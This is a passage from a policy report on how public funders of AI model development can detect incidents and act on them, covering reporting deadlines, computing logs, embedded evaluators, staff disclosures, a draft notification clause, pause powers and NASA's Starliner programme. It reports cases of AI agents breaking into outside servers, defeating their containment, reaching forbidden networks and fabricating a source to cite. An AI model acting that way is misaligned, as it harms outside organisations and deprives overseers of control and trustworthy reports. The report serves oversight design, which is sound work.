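| California | 15 days after discovery | 26 August | Probably not: nobody was hurt, and the agent got past a website's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 14 August | Probably not, for the same reasons, even if the Act had been in force |
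| EU code | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement | 16 August | Doubtful: the breach was minor, the server was in Australia and the agent was internal |

If the rule had applied, any of these deadlines would have produced a report 15 to 27 days before OpenAI's email. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definitions better, because the agents defeated controls that OpenAI built to contain them. But lawyers could argue over whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deception, and whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

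The reports also go to an emergency office or a regulator, which may lack the duty or the power to pass them on to a funder. A funder that relies on legally required reporting may therefore learn of an incident in its own programme from the press.

Australia is preparing its own rules. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, though HeadTopics noted that the deadline was still unclear. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting and admitted that disclosure was currently at their discretion.

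OpenAI has meanwhile written its own rules for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for such reporting, according to a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. On 16 September the company published the rules as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside, have no fixed timetable. These probably include the cases a funder would most want to hear of quickly, such as a break-in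 at another organisation.

One of the six reports covers an October 2025 incident in which a model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then tried to cite it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes the case, which the public learned of eleven months later. Nobody was hurt, but a funder would want to know early that a model it was paying for had begun to fabricate evidence.

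Public bodies can be slow as well. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit which found that Services Australia, the agency OpenAI kept waiting, took 50 days or more after becoming aware of a data breach to tell the privacy regulator in 117 of 165 cases. A reporting duty needs someone responsible for it in both the organisation that reports and the one that receives the report.

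### Computing logs

A public supercomputer's own records give its operator one source of information that does not depend on the developer's candour. Users request machines through a program called a scheduler, which records each job's account and project, the number of processors, the start and end times, and whether the job finished or crashed. Other instruments measure how hard the processors are working and how much power they draw. Network equipment can record which addresses the machines contact, when, and how much data they send.

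These records can reveal a job that belongs to no approved project, or a run that continues after the developer has reported stopping it. They may also reveal theft. An 800-gigabyte file containing a 400-billion-parameter model would take almost two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line, and few legitimate jobs would send that much data to an unfamiliar address. But a careful thief could send the file in small pieces over several weeks or carry it out on a disk.

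The same records contain little information about the model's behaviour. A processor draws about the same power whether the model is writing a poem or planning an intrusion. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the operator can see that a machine contacted a government website but not what it requested. The Medicare agent was supposed to be doing research on the internet, so a visit to an official statistics page would have looked normal. Somebody had to read the agent's transcript or examine the portal's server to find the break-in.

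Logs would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case. All three alerts that brought in OpenAI's responders came from ordinary infrastructure monitoring: a network scan in June, the failure of Artifactory in July and unusual account activity two weeks later. The operator of a public machine could have seen the scan, but OpenAI's staff also saw it, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. Because a network scan on a shared research machine may be a student's experiment, an operator who knew less about the work would have needed an instruction to report such alerts to the funder.

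The funder should agree with the operator on a short list of events that trigger an automatic alert. Sensible candidates are jobs outside the approved project, network scans, very large outgoing transfers, and successful connections from a machine that is meant to be offline. An alert could reach the funder within minutes, with no action from the developer. The operator can send monthly totals for everything else.

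This arrangement covers only work on the public machine. The EUROPA consortium, for example, could pretrain its model on a European supercomputer and then test agents on a commercial cloud service. Most of the failures in the table involved agents using tools, and running such agents takes far fewer processors than pretraining and is easy to move elsewhere. If the programme relies on logs, the agreement should require the developer to run agents on the public machine or to provide equivalent records from any other machine it uses.

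### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with standing access to its systems and staff. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a three-step proposal for slowing AI development. The first step was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman supported the proposal and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

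A funder should not treat either promise as oversight until the company has named the evaluators and published what they may see and whom they may tell. Under the reporting framework that OpenAI published four days after Amodei's essay, the company's own safety and alignment staff investigate incidents and decide whether to disclose them.

The closest precedent is the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. The report begins with a statement that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. Every funder could ask for such a statement, so that readers know whether missing material might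 change the result.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the review covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the internet access that an internal team had noticed in May. Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms, which excluded a separate compromise of its own infrastructure. The reviewers started after the event, so they could explain it but could not shorten the lag.

On 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, an evaluator with standing access could have read the security team's incident reports and asked why an evaluation in which agents were attacking their own surroundings was still running. The benefit of such access is easily overstated, because OpenAI's own staff had the same information and more experience of its systems. An outsider's main advantage would have been that nobody was waiting for them to deliver the evaluation's results.

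METR wants outside investigators to trace AI agents' misbehaviour to its causes. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents had tried to deceive people, and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, which would be too slow for a first warning, but an evaluator already on site could tell the funder the basic facts at once.

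An embedded evaluator could also search transcripts regularly, without waiting for an alert. Anthropic's review found three old incidents within about a day. The same search, run monthly, would have found the April incident by late May or early June, assuming that Anthropic already knew what to look for. That assumption may be too generous, because OpenAI's disclosure suggested what to look for. OpenAI says that hindsight also helped it recognise more of the relevant behaviour in old runs. A regular search works best for kinds of failure that have already occurred somewhere.

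Access is of little use to the funder if the evaluator may speak only to the developer. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the incidents. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. Neither man had a contract with OpenAI, but a funder has one with the developer and can use it to let the evaluator report directly to the funder's officials without the developer's approval. The developer could remove trade secrets from the written report if it marked each omission.

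The funder should also pay the evaluator, because someone whose contract depends on the developer may be reluctant to raise a doubtful case. After a year of sharing an office with the engineers, an evaluator may also come to see faults as they do. Replacing the evaluator every year or two would help, though each new one would need several weeks to learn the systems. For a small programme with one model and a few dozen staff, two visits a month might be enough and would cost much less than a resident evaluator.

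### Staff disclosures

In several of the 2026 cases, someone inside the company knew of the problem before anyone outside did. An internal team saw agents on the internet in May and, according to Reuters, officials knew about the German wiki. Any funder would have wanted to know about both. Staff can report information that was never recorded, but the law protects them only for certain disclosures to certain people.

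American federal law is the most helpful to a funder. Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code prohibits reprisals against employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, gross mismanagement of an award, or a breach of law connected with an award. The protection covers reports to the federal official who oversees the contract or grant, among others, so an engineer on a federally funded training run can take evidence of such a danger straight to the funder. Protection is less certain for someone who reports a minor containment failure that colleagues have already repaired, because the danger may no longer look substantial.

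California's frontier AI Act protects certain staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the Act, made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A federal funder would probably count as a federal authority, but the Act lists no other kind of funder, so an engineer who reported to a state research agency or a foreign government would need to find protection elsewhere.

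The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, and since August 2026 the list has included the AI Act. They may report to their employer or to a designated authority, which a funding body normally isn't. Japan's law also mainly covers breaches of listed statutes. If an engineer at Noetra told NEDO about a containment failure that broke no statute, the law might not protect them.

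The funding agreement can fill part of this gap. It can require the developer to tell all programme staff, including contractors, that they may speak to a named official at the funder, and to remove any confidentiality clause that would forbid it. It can also make retaliation a breach of the agreement, which gives the funder a remedy against the company but may not help an engineer who has been dismissed. The funder should therefore protect the identity of anyone who comes forward, though this is difficult on a small team, where only three people may have known about the fault.

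Staff disclosure is too unpredictable to be the main source of information. Most engineers like their colleagues and many own shares in the company, which can discourage them from reporting problems. An employee who has seen one odd log entry may also reasonably expect someone else to deal with it. But the channel costs little to maintain, and it is the only one of the four that could reveal a decision to hide something.

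### A notification clause

The standard terms of American, European and Japanese funders mostly ask for notice of events that hinder or delay the work. A safety clause needs a trigger that an engineer can recognise without judging how serious the event is. An American grant for coronavirus research had a trigger of this kind, based on how much faster the altered viruses grew. For an AI programme, the wording might be:

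1. The developer shall notify the funder's incident officer, [name, telephone number and secure address], or the named deputy, within 24 hours if a model in the programme:
   a. connects to a network or outside system that its task did not permit;
   b. gains access to any system, file or account without its owner's permission, including the developer's own; or
   c. behaves in a way that leads staff to stop a run, disconnect a service or revoke a credential.
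2. The developer shall give the same notice if anyone copies the model's weights to a place not on the approved list.
3. The 24 hours begin when any employee, contractor or automatic alert identifies the event, whether or not anyone knows its cause or has repaired the fault.
4. Every 30 days the developer shall search the transcripts of all runs in which a model could use tools, looking for the events in paragraph 1. It shall finish within seven days and report the result, even if it found nothing.
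5. If the event affects another organisation's system, the developer shall tell that organisation within the same 24 hours. It shall speak to a person with authority to act and confirm that they have understood the message.
6. Prompt notice shall not in itself be a reason to withhold support. Late notice may be.

The first paragraph deliberately leaves out failed attempts. Agents looking for software packages or web pages may be blocked hundreds of times a day, and an officer who received a message each time would soon stop reading them. The developer could instead send a monthly count, which would show any sudden rise.

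Suppose a government had been co-funding the model behind the Medicare breach under this clause. On 18 June the agent made a server carry out instructions without permission, which clearly meets paragraph 1(b), although the harm was minor and the agent was allowed to use the internet. Nobody at OpenAI knew until 11 August. With the deadline alone, the funder and Services Australia would therefore both have heard by 12 August, 55 days after the event but 29 days sooner than the email. A telephone call to a responsible official would also have avoided the wait in a public inbox.

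The monthly search could have saved more time, cutting the lag from 84 days to at most 38. At worst, a search would have begun 30 days after the breach and taken a week, so with a day for notification the funder would have heard by 26 July. But the search would have had to pick out the breach from a vast number of ordinary web requests. OpenAI found it in a review of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and began that review only after learning from the Hugging Face attack what to look for.

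The clause would have worked better in the Hugging Face case. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, so the clause would have required a call to the funder by about 27 May, some 45 days before the attack. But the call would have depended on that team knowing about the clause. The developer should put the officer's number in the instructions that its engineers and on-call staff already use, and the funder should test the arrangement once or twice a year with a practice incident.

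## Acting on a finding

The agreement should settle in advance who can make which decisions, because officials who have to argue about their powers during an incident will probably end up doing nothing. For example, an engineer might telephone the funder's incident officer on a Friday evening to report that a model in the programme has reached a network it had no permission to use. The officer would have to decide within hours whether training may continue, and would probably know less about the event than the engineer.

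### From an alarm to a decision

The more harm a mistaken decision would do, the more evidence it should require. Saving files costs almost nothing, a pause wastes expensive computing time, and a demand for repayment could bankrupt a small company.

Someone other than the original tester should confirm a finding by repeating the run from the same checkpoint with the same settings. The original tester may have made a mistake, as AISI did when it gave models too much access at the start of its hardest cyber test. But if a repeat doesn't show the behaviour, that is only weak evidence of a false alarm. If a model exceeds its limits in 5% of runs, ten repeats have a 60% chance of missing the behaviour. Testers would need 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

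Confirming a report can take days, so the officer should order the developer to preserve evidence as soon as a credible one arrives. The order should cover the checkpoint, transcripts, settings, access logs and staff messages, and the developer should pass it on to any cloud provider. Some systems delete old logs automatically. Engineers will also want to repair the fault at once, but they should copy the affected machine first because the repair may erase traces of how the fault arose.

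The type of pause depends on what it would prevent. If a weight file has been stolen, the developer has to revoke credentials and close the route the thief used, and stopping a training run doesn't help. If a model has misused its tools, the developer can take them away while other training continues. If a required test is missing, holding back the release may be enough. A full pause makes sense when the training itself may be causing the danger, for example by rewarding the bad behaviour, or when nobody yet knows which part of the system is at fault.

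Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers who could order a pause if the US government itself ran a project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She suggests that any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it could manipulate people. The staff might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's audit and risk teams. A credible threat would go to a board within several more hours for a final decision. She accepts that somebody could use this power for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the two teams quickly review the request.

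The agreement for a co-funded programme can require the developer to let its engineers pause training, and can give the funder's incident officer the same power. Limiting each pause to 72 hours would keep the cost of a false alarm tolerable, at about $1.44 million for 10,000 idle chips. If the funder's officer orders a pause and the alarm proves false, the funder should pay that cost and extend the deadlines, because the developer will otherwise resist every order.

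Whoever orders a longer pause should write into the order what would end it, so that the developer can plan the repair and officials cannot quietly lower the standard as the delay becomes embarrassing. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. She concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

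A narrower condition may be enough for the less capable models in most public programmes. After an escape from a test environment, for example, the funder could ask the developer to explain how the model got out, list the changes made since, and complete 300 repeat runs without an escape. That many clean runs would show with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 1%, provided the model did not recognise the test.

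A pause is a precaution and need not imply that anyone is at fault. The funder should recover money only after it has proved a breach of the agreement and the developer has had a chance to reply, because recovery is a penalty. If officials treat the two alike, engineers will learn that reporting a fault costs their employer money.

The funder should inform the regulator of a finding, even before confirming it, if people outside the programme may be in danger or the event may meet a legal definition. Developers may tell the funder less as a result. This is a real drawback, but a funder that kept a serious incident from the regulator would be helping to conceal it. The agreement should state the rule plainly, so that no confidentiality clause prevents the funder from informing the regulator.

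One way to divide these powers is as follows:

| Decision | Who should hold the power | Evidence needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Funder's incident officer | Any credible report | Immediate; review after 90 days |
| Short pause, partial or full | Developer's technical staff or the incident officer | Reasonable suspicion, with written reasons | Ends after 72 hours unless the panel extends it |
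| Longer pause | A safety panel outside the programme office | A confirmed finding, or a serious danger that nobody can yet rule out | Until the developer meets the written conditions; review every 30 days |
| Permission to resume | The same panel | Proof that the developer has met the conditions | Decision within ten working days of receiving the proof |
| Withholding or recovery of money | Funder's finance and legal officials | Proven breach of a term | After the developer's reply |
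| Notice to the regulator | Incident officer | Possible danger to outsiders, or an event that may be legally reportable | Within 24 hours |

### Leverage as the money is paid out

A funder may have the right to order a pause and still be unable to make the developer obey. It usually applies pressure by withholding money it has not yet paid, and that amount shrinks with each payment. If the public pays 30% of the cost of a five-year project in equal yearly tranches, each tranche is 6% of the total cost, so after four years the funder has only that 6% left to withhold. A developer that expects to earn more than that from an early launch could ignore the order and give up the last tranche.

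The funder could pay more of its share late, for example 3% of the total cost in each of the first three years, 6% in the fourth and 15% in the fifth. Or it could keep equal tranches and require the developer to repay half of what it has received if it seriously breaches the agreement. The table shows how much the funder could withhold or recover under each plan, as a share of the project's total cost:

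| After year | Equal tranches | Larger late payments | Equal tranches, half repayable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| 4 | 6% | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Paying late is safer for the funder because it still holds the money, but the developer has to borrow in the meantime. On a $1 billion project, its debt would be $30 million after the first year, $60 million after the second and $90 million after each of the next two. Interest at 8% would come to about $22 million, or 2% of the project's cost. A rich company could easily afford that, but a start-up might not find a lender.

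A repayment clause avoids this problem and still applies after the last payment, when users may discover a failure that the tests missed. But the developer will have spent the money on chips and salaries, and a government that sues an insolvent company will recover very little, so the clause works best when a parent company or bank guarantees the debt. The clause also needs a precise definition of serious breach, or the parties could spend years in court over whether a skipped test counts as one.

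A funder can stop work on its machines immediately, without going to court, by withdrawing computing time. The effect depends on what other machines the developer has. Domyn, which leads the EUROPA consortium, has its own cluster of 5,760 chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. It could continue there if it had a copy of the latest checkpoint. The agreement should therefore forbid the developer from moving a paused model elsewhere. It should also say whether paused time expires. EUROPA's allocation lasts a year, so a three-month pause could take away a quarter of its computing time. A funder could restore the lost time if the developer had reported the problem promptly.

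In Japan, Noetra is starting on machines run by commercial providers, so NEDO has no cluster of its own to switch off. Noetra plans to run about 27,500 of its own processors from June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). If Noetra buys them with project money, NEDO will own them under its standard contract, and NEDO's leverage could increase halfway through the project. If private investors pay for them, Noetra will find it easier to continue without NEDO.

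The timing of Japan's payments partly offsets this advantage. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reports around 390 billion yen for fiscal 2026 and an expected total of about 1 trillion yen over five years. Roughly 39% of the support would therefore be paid in the first year, when the reviewers know least about the developer. If NEDO spread the rest evenly, about 15% would remain after year four. The state would still be in a much stronger position than with the 6% in the earlier example, because it is paying for nearly all of the commissioned work.

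A funder that cuts off support may also lose oversight of the model. The developer still has the weights after leaving the programme, and it may no longer have to report incidents or admit testers unless the funding agreement specifically requires it. The funder's rights to test the model and be told of incidents should therefore continue after the funding ends, for as long as the developer keeps or uses the model.

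### The soft budget constraint

A funder may not want to withhold money even when it has plenty left to withhold. The economist János Kornai, studying socialist economies, described state firms that lost money and expected the government to rescue them. He called this a soft budget constraint, because a budget does little to limit a firm that can count on more money. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the concept to market economies too and compares it with other commitment problems, in which someone makes a threat they will later have good reason to drop.

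The same thing can happen to a safety condition. Suppose a government has paid 24 units of a planned 30 when testers find that the model gives dangerous help with biology. Paying the last 6 would produce a finished model that the responsible officials value at 10. The 24 units are gone whatever they decide, so paying leaves them 4 units better off than stopping. The developer can do the same sum, and may have taken less care over its training data because it never believed the government would stop paying. The officials' valuation also leaves out the harm the model might do to other people.

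Public promises make stopping a project even less attractive. When Japan's industry ministry announced its support for Noetra, it presented the project as a way to help the country catch up with the United States and China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. A minister who stopped the project would have to explain what happened to that aim.

Japan also has no obvious replacement for Noetra. Asia Today's *日, 美·유럽과 '로봇 두뇌' 개발…제조업AI 승부수* reports that NEDO chose one consortium from 15 proposals. The losing bidders might return, but Noetra has engineers from several of the country's leading technology companies and investment from 44 companies and organisations, so NEDO would have to find a comparable team outside that group. NEDO could legally end the arrangement when the first contract expires in March 2028, but doing so would probably leave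 Japan without its national model for a year or more.

South Korea has shown that a funder with several recipients can drop one. In August 2026 it eliminated Motif Technologies despite the start-up's strong results on global benchmarks, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Three teams remained, so the programme could continue without delay. It could also continue if the ministry dropped a team for concealing an incident.

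The government is now planning a separate frontier programme that could reduce this advantage. It would invest 4.7 trillion won in equity, most of it for 10,000 advanced processors, and participating companies would have to match the public money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). One idea under discussion was a special purpose company, a single firm that exists only for the project, but the ministry had not decided on this as of the end of September (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Equity in a single firm would make the state's constraint on the project especially soft, because the state could not easily get its money back and would destroy the value of its own shares if it stopped the work.

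*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the existing contest continues and that the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, a month before the new programme starts. Asked about the confusion among the companies, the second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, pointed out that the guidelines already let the government adjust or suspend support depending on its budget (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*). That wording protects public funds but does not list a dangerous model as a reason to suspend support.

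Supporters of a single developer can fairly reply that competition is expensive for a country with a small budget. If three teams shared 10,000 processors equally, each would have about 3,300, and a run that took 60 days on the full cluster would take 180. By then foreign developers might have released another generation of models. Ryu has said that the gap with the leaders widened after April 2026. About ten experts whom the ministry consulted in May and June reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale. They came from major AI companies, which might receive the money, but their possible self-interest does not affect the calculation of training times.

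Competitors can also be hard to find. After the first round, no eliminated company wanted the extra place the ministry had opened, and an official at one start-up called running a large consortium "a heavy burden" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026)). A contest that exhausts small companies may end up with a single developer anyway.

A funder can concentrate its processors on one developer and still reduce what it would lose by stopping that developer's work. It could give a second, smaller team about a tenth of the computing time, enough to keep its engineers together. It could also reserve the right to give the latest checkpoint, data and code to another team if the developer refused to meet a safety condition. The new team would need months to learn the system but would not have to start from scratch. The funder would have to require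 regular delivery of these files, because a developer is unlikely to hand them over during a dispute.

### Separating promotion from inspection

Officials who have promised a national model should not decide alone whether it is too dangerous to finish. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power when the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, became responsible for both encouraging commercial reactors and regulating their safety. During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the commission's rules were too weak in several areas, including radiation protection.

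In October 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated commercial plants, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, nuclear weapons and naval reactors. A safety official could then delay a private reactor without setting back their own agency's research programme.

The reform did less for the government's own weapons plants. The agency that ran them remained largely responsible for their safety until Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1989. The Department of Energy must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but it need not accept them, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. A co-funded AI programme resembles those plants in that the state is a party to the work. A new regulator for private AI companies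 would not remove the funder's conflict of interest if the regulator lacked authority over state-supported projects or was reluctant to use that authority.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board of her proposed government-run project to have stronger powers. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or forbid the training of larger models and certain internal uses. The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, and would judge whether a step was safe without deciding how the country should use the model. Under the board, one team would audit the project's safety work and another would estimate the risk at each stage. The second team would take no part in managing the risk, because people who have to balance safety against national advantage may start to underestimate the danger.

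There is a reasonable case against complete separation. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report from the US National Research Council that called for a clear distinction between assessing and managing risk but did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. The shortage of qualified AI reviewers also makes it harder to fill two sets of posts. An inspector who never attends the programme's technical meetings could miss a remark that explains an odd result.

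A funder can have a separate safety panel decide on long pauses and on resuming work. The programme office would keep control of the budget and the performance goals, and its engineers could brief the panel, but the office would have no vote on the panel's decisions. Parliament or another ministry would appoint the members for the length of the project and fix the panel's budget at the start, so that members could not lose their jobs over an unwelcome decision. In Japan, this would mean moving the decision outside both NEDO and the economy ministry, since the ministry directs NEDO and promised the model.

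A contract can give such a panel authority over one developer, but only legislation can extend that authority to developers that never took public money, or protect the panel from a government that wants to abolish it.

### The European Commission's two roles

The European Commission both promotes EUROPA's model and enforces the AI Act, the EU law that will apply to it. When the Commission announced the winner, its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the project would show that Europe "can match the best while staying true to our values" (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The contest had only one winner, and AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* notes that Europe has no fallback if the consortium fails.

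As a regulator, the Commission has powers that few funders could obtain by contract. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are serious risks that the most capable models may pose across the EU. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

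The Commission keeps these powers when the public support ends, so it can still demand documents and impose a fine after EUROPA has used all its computing time. The two roles can also reinforce each other. According to AI Central, the winner had to commit to complying with the AI Act, so a breach of the Act might also be a breach of the award.

However, these powers may come too late to help a funder. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. A developer that expects to cross the threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission early, but the Commission's authority to demand an evaluation in the middle of pretraining is less certain. A recall order would also achieve little after an open release.

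The strictest duties might not apply automatically either. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. AI Central describes EUROPA's planned model as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. With 15 trillion tokens of training data, the model would cross the threshold only if it used more than about 110 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would then have to impose extra duties by choice on a project it had selected and praised.

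The conflict extends into the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024 with units for regulation and safety alongside others for research and innovation. These units can keep their files separate, but they share senior managers and a political leadership that wants European models to succeed. Even if a lenient decision were correct, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the Commission had treated EUROPA as it would treat an American company.

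As a partial safeguard, the Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk, but the office still decides whether to act. For models it has funded, the Commission could promise, without changing the law, to let independent experts carry out every evaluation and to publish its reasons within a fixed time whenever it declines to follow an alert.

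## Failures in other publicly funded projects

The co-funded AI programmes are too new to show how a funder performs over many years when other organisations do the work. American agencies have been in that position for longer. They have funded spacecraft, virus research and a solar factory, and inspectors later examined what the agencies could have known.

### NASA's Commercial Crew Program

When the space shuttle retired in 2011, NASA could no longer send astronauts to the International Space Station itself. In 2014 it awarded Boeing a $4.2 billion fixed-price contract and SpaceX a $2.6 billion one to develop and fly capsules. The companies own the vehicles and NASA buys the transport, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. NASA pays when a company reaches milestones such as a design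 review or a test flight, and the company normally covers any cost overrun.

NASA distinguishes "insight" from "oversight". Engineers with insight read a company's data, attend its reviews and watch its tests. Engineers with oversight also approve or direct what the company does. Arm's-length oversight of an AI programme is closer to what NASA calls insight. The Commercial Crew programme relied heavily on insight during development, but NASA kept the final decision on whether each capsule was safe enough to carry astronauts, a step it calls human-rating certification.

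Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew in December 2019, with nobody on board. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), its software had read the wrong time from the rocket about 11 hours before launch. Once in space, the capsule followed commands for the wrong stage of the mission and used so much fuel that it could not reach the International Space Station. This prompted engineers to recheck the rest of the code while the capsule was in orbit, and they found another error. It could have made the service module, which held the main engines, hit the crew capsule after the two separated. They corrected the error before landing.

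Boeing had tested the software in segments, and its launch simulation stopped when the capsule left the rocket, just before the wrong clock would have caused trouble. A NASA engineer could have noticed this without reading any code, because the test plan would have shown where the simulation ended.

In March 2020 NASA promised to place its own staff with Boeing's software team, carry out more software audits and improve its independent verification, in which a separate group checks that the software works as intended. A joint review ended that July with 80 recommendations. About half concerned software development and systems testing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NASA Steps Up Boeing Software Scrutiny With Lessons From SpaceX*. A separate NASA investigation recommended that the agency review and approve a contractor's plans for testing hazards before the tests took place. That would give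 NASA some of what it calls "oversight" (approving a contractor's decisions) as well as "insight" (monitoring the contractor's work).

### The crewed flight of 2024

The Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a time it could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA later brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in space, on a mission planned to last 8 to 14 days. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent. The official investigation, described in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), found that anyone on board would have died if the one remaining backup had failed too.

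NASA (2026) published that investigation in February and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators named three root causes, all organisational. NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme had left the agency without enough knowledge of the spacecraft. Boeing had let thrusters operate outside the conditions it had qualified them for. The programme's staff wanted two successful providers so much that they accepted extra risk.

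Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, showed that its thrusters might overheat, and thrusters failed on that flight and on the second uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that earlier investigations had often stopped short of the cause, applied a fix or accepted the fault as unexplained. More access would not have corrected that decision, because the managers already had the warning and misjudged it.

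However, they did not have every warning. The propulsion system was supposed to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two failures, but its design had never met this requirement. Nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the crewed launch, according to SpaceQ (2026). A closer review could have found it years earlier, since the requirement and the drawings already existed.

In June 2026 the inspector general also found that NASA had never used its limited contractual right to data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it did not fully analyse the failures that occurred in simulated flights. After 2019 NASA had concentrated on software, where the previous faults had occurred, but the next serious failure was in the propulsion system.

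Some of NASA's staff did have doubts. One told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed," according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). Others felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The schedule made it harder to act on doubts. Over the five years before the crewed flight, the planned launch was less than six months away for a total of 41 months. During those months, anyone who proposed a long new test was also proposing to delay the launch.

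NASA also took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, a delay the inspector general blames partly on ambiguous rules. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought an early classification would have made it much clearer who should decide how the crew came home.

NASA has since begun to move from insight towards direct oversight and to rebuild its own engineering skills, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). It also accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. The recommendations, listed in Howell's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026), include giving NASA access to simulator tests and clarifying the mishap rules.

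Another of the inspector general's six recommendations is that NASA defer payments for Starliner's later missions until it has certified the capsule. Milestone payments are meant to make a company prove its work before it is paid, but NASA had authorised further Boeing flights that might never take place, and the inspector general questioned $127.9 million of the resulting payments. In 2019, the inspector general had already questioned $187 million that NASA paid Boeing to speed up the work (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2026).

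### SpaceX under the same programme

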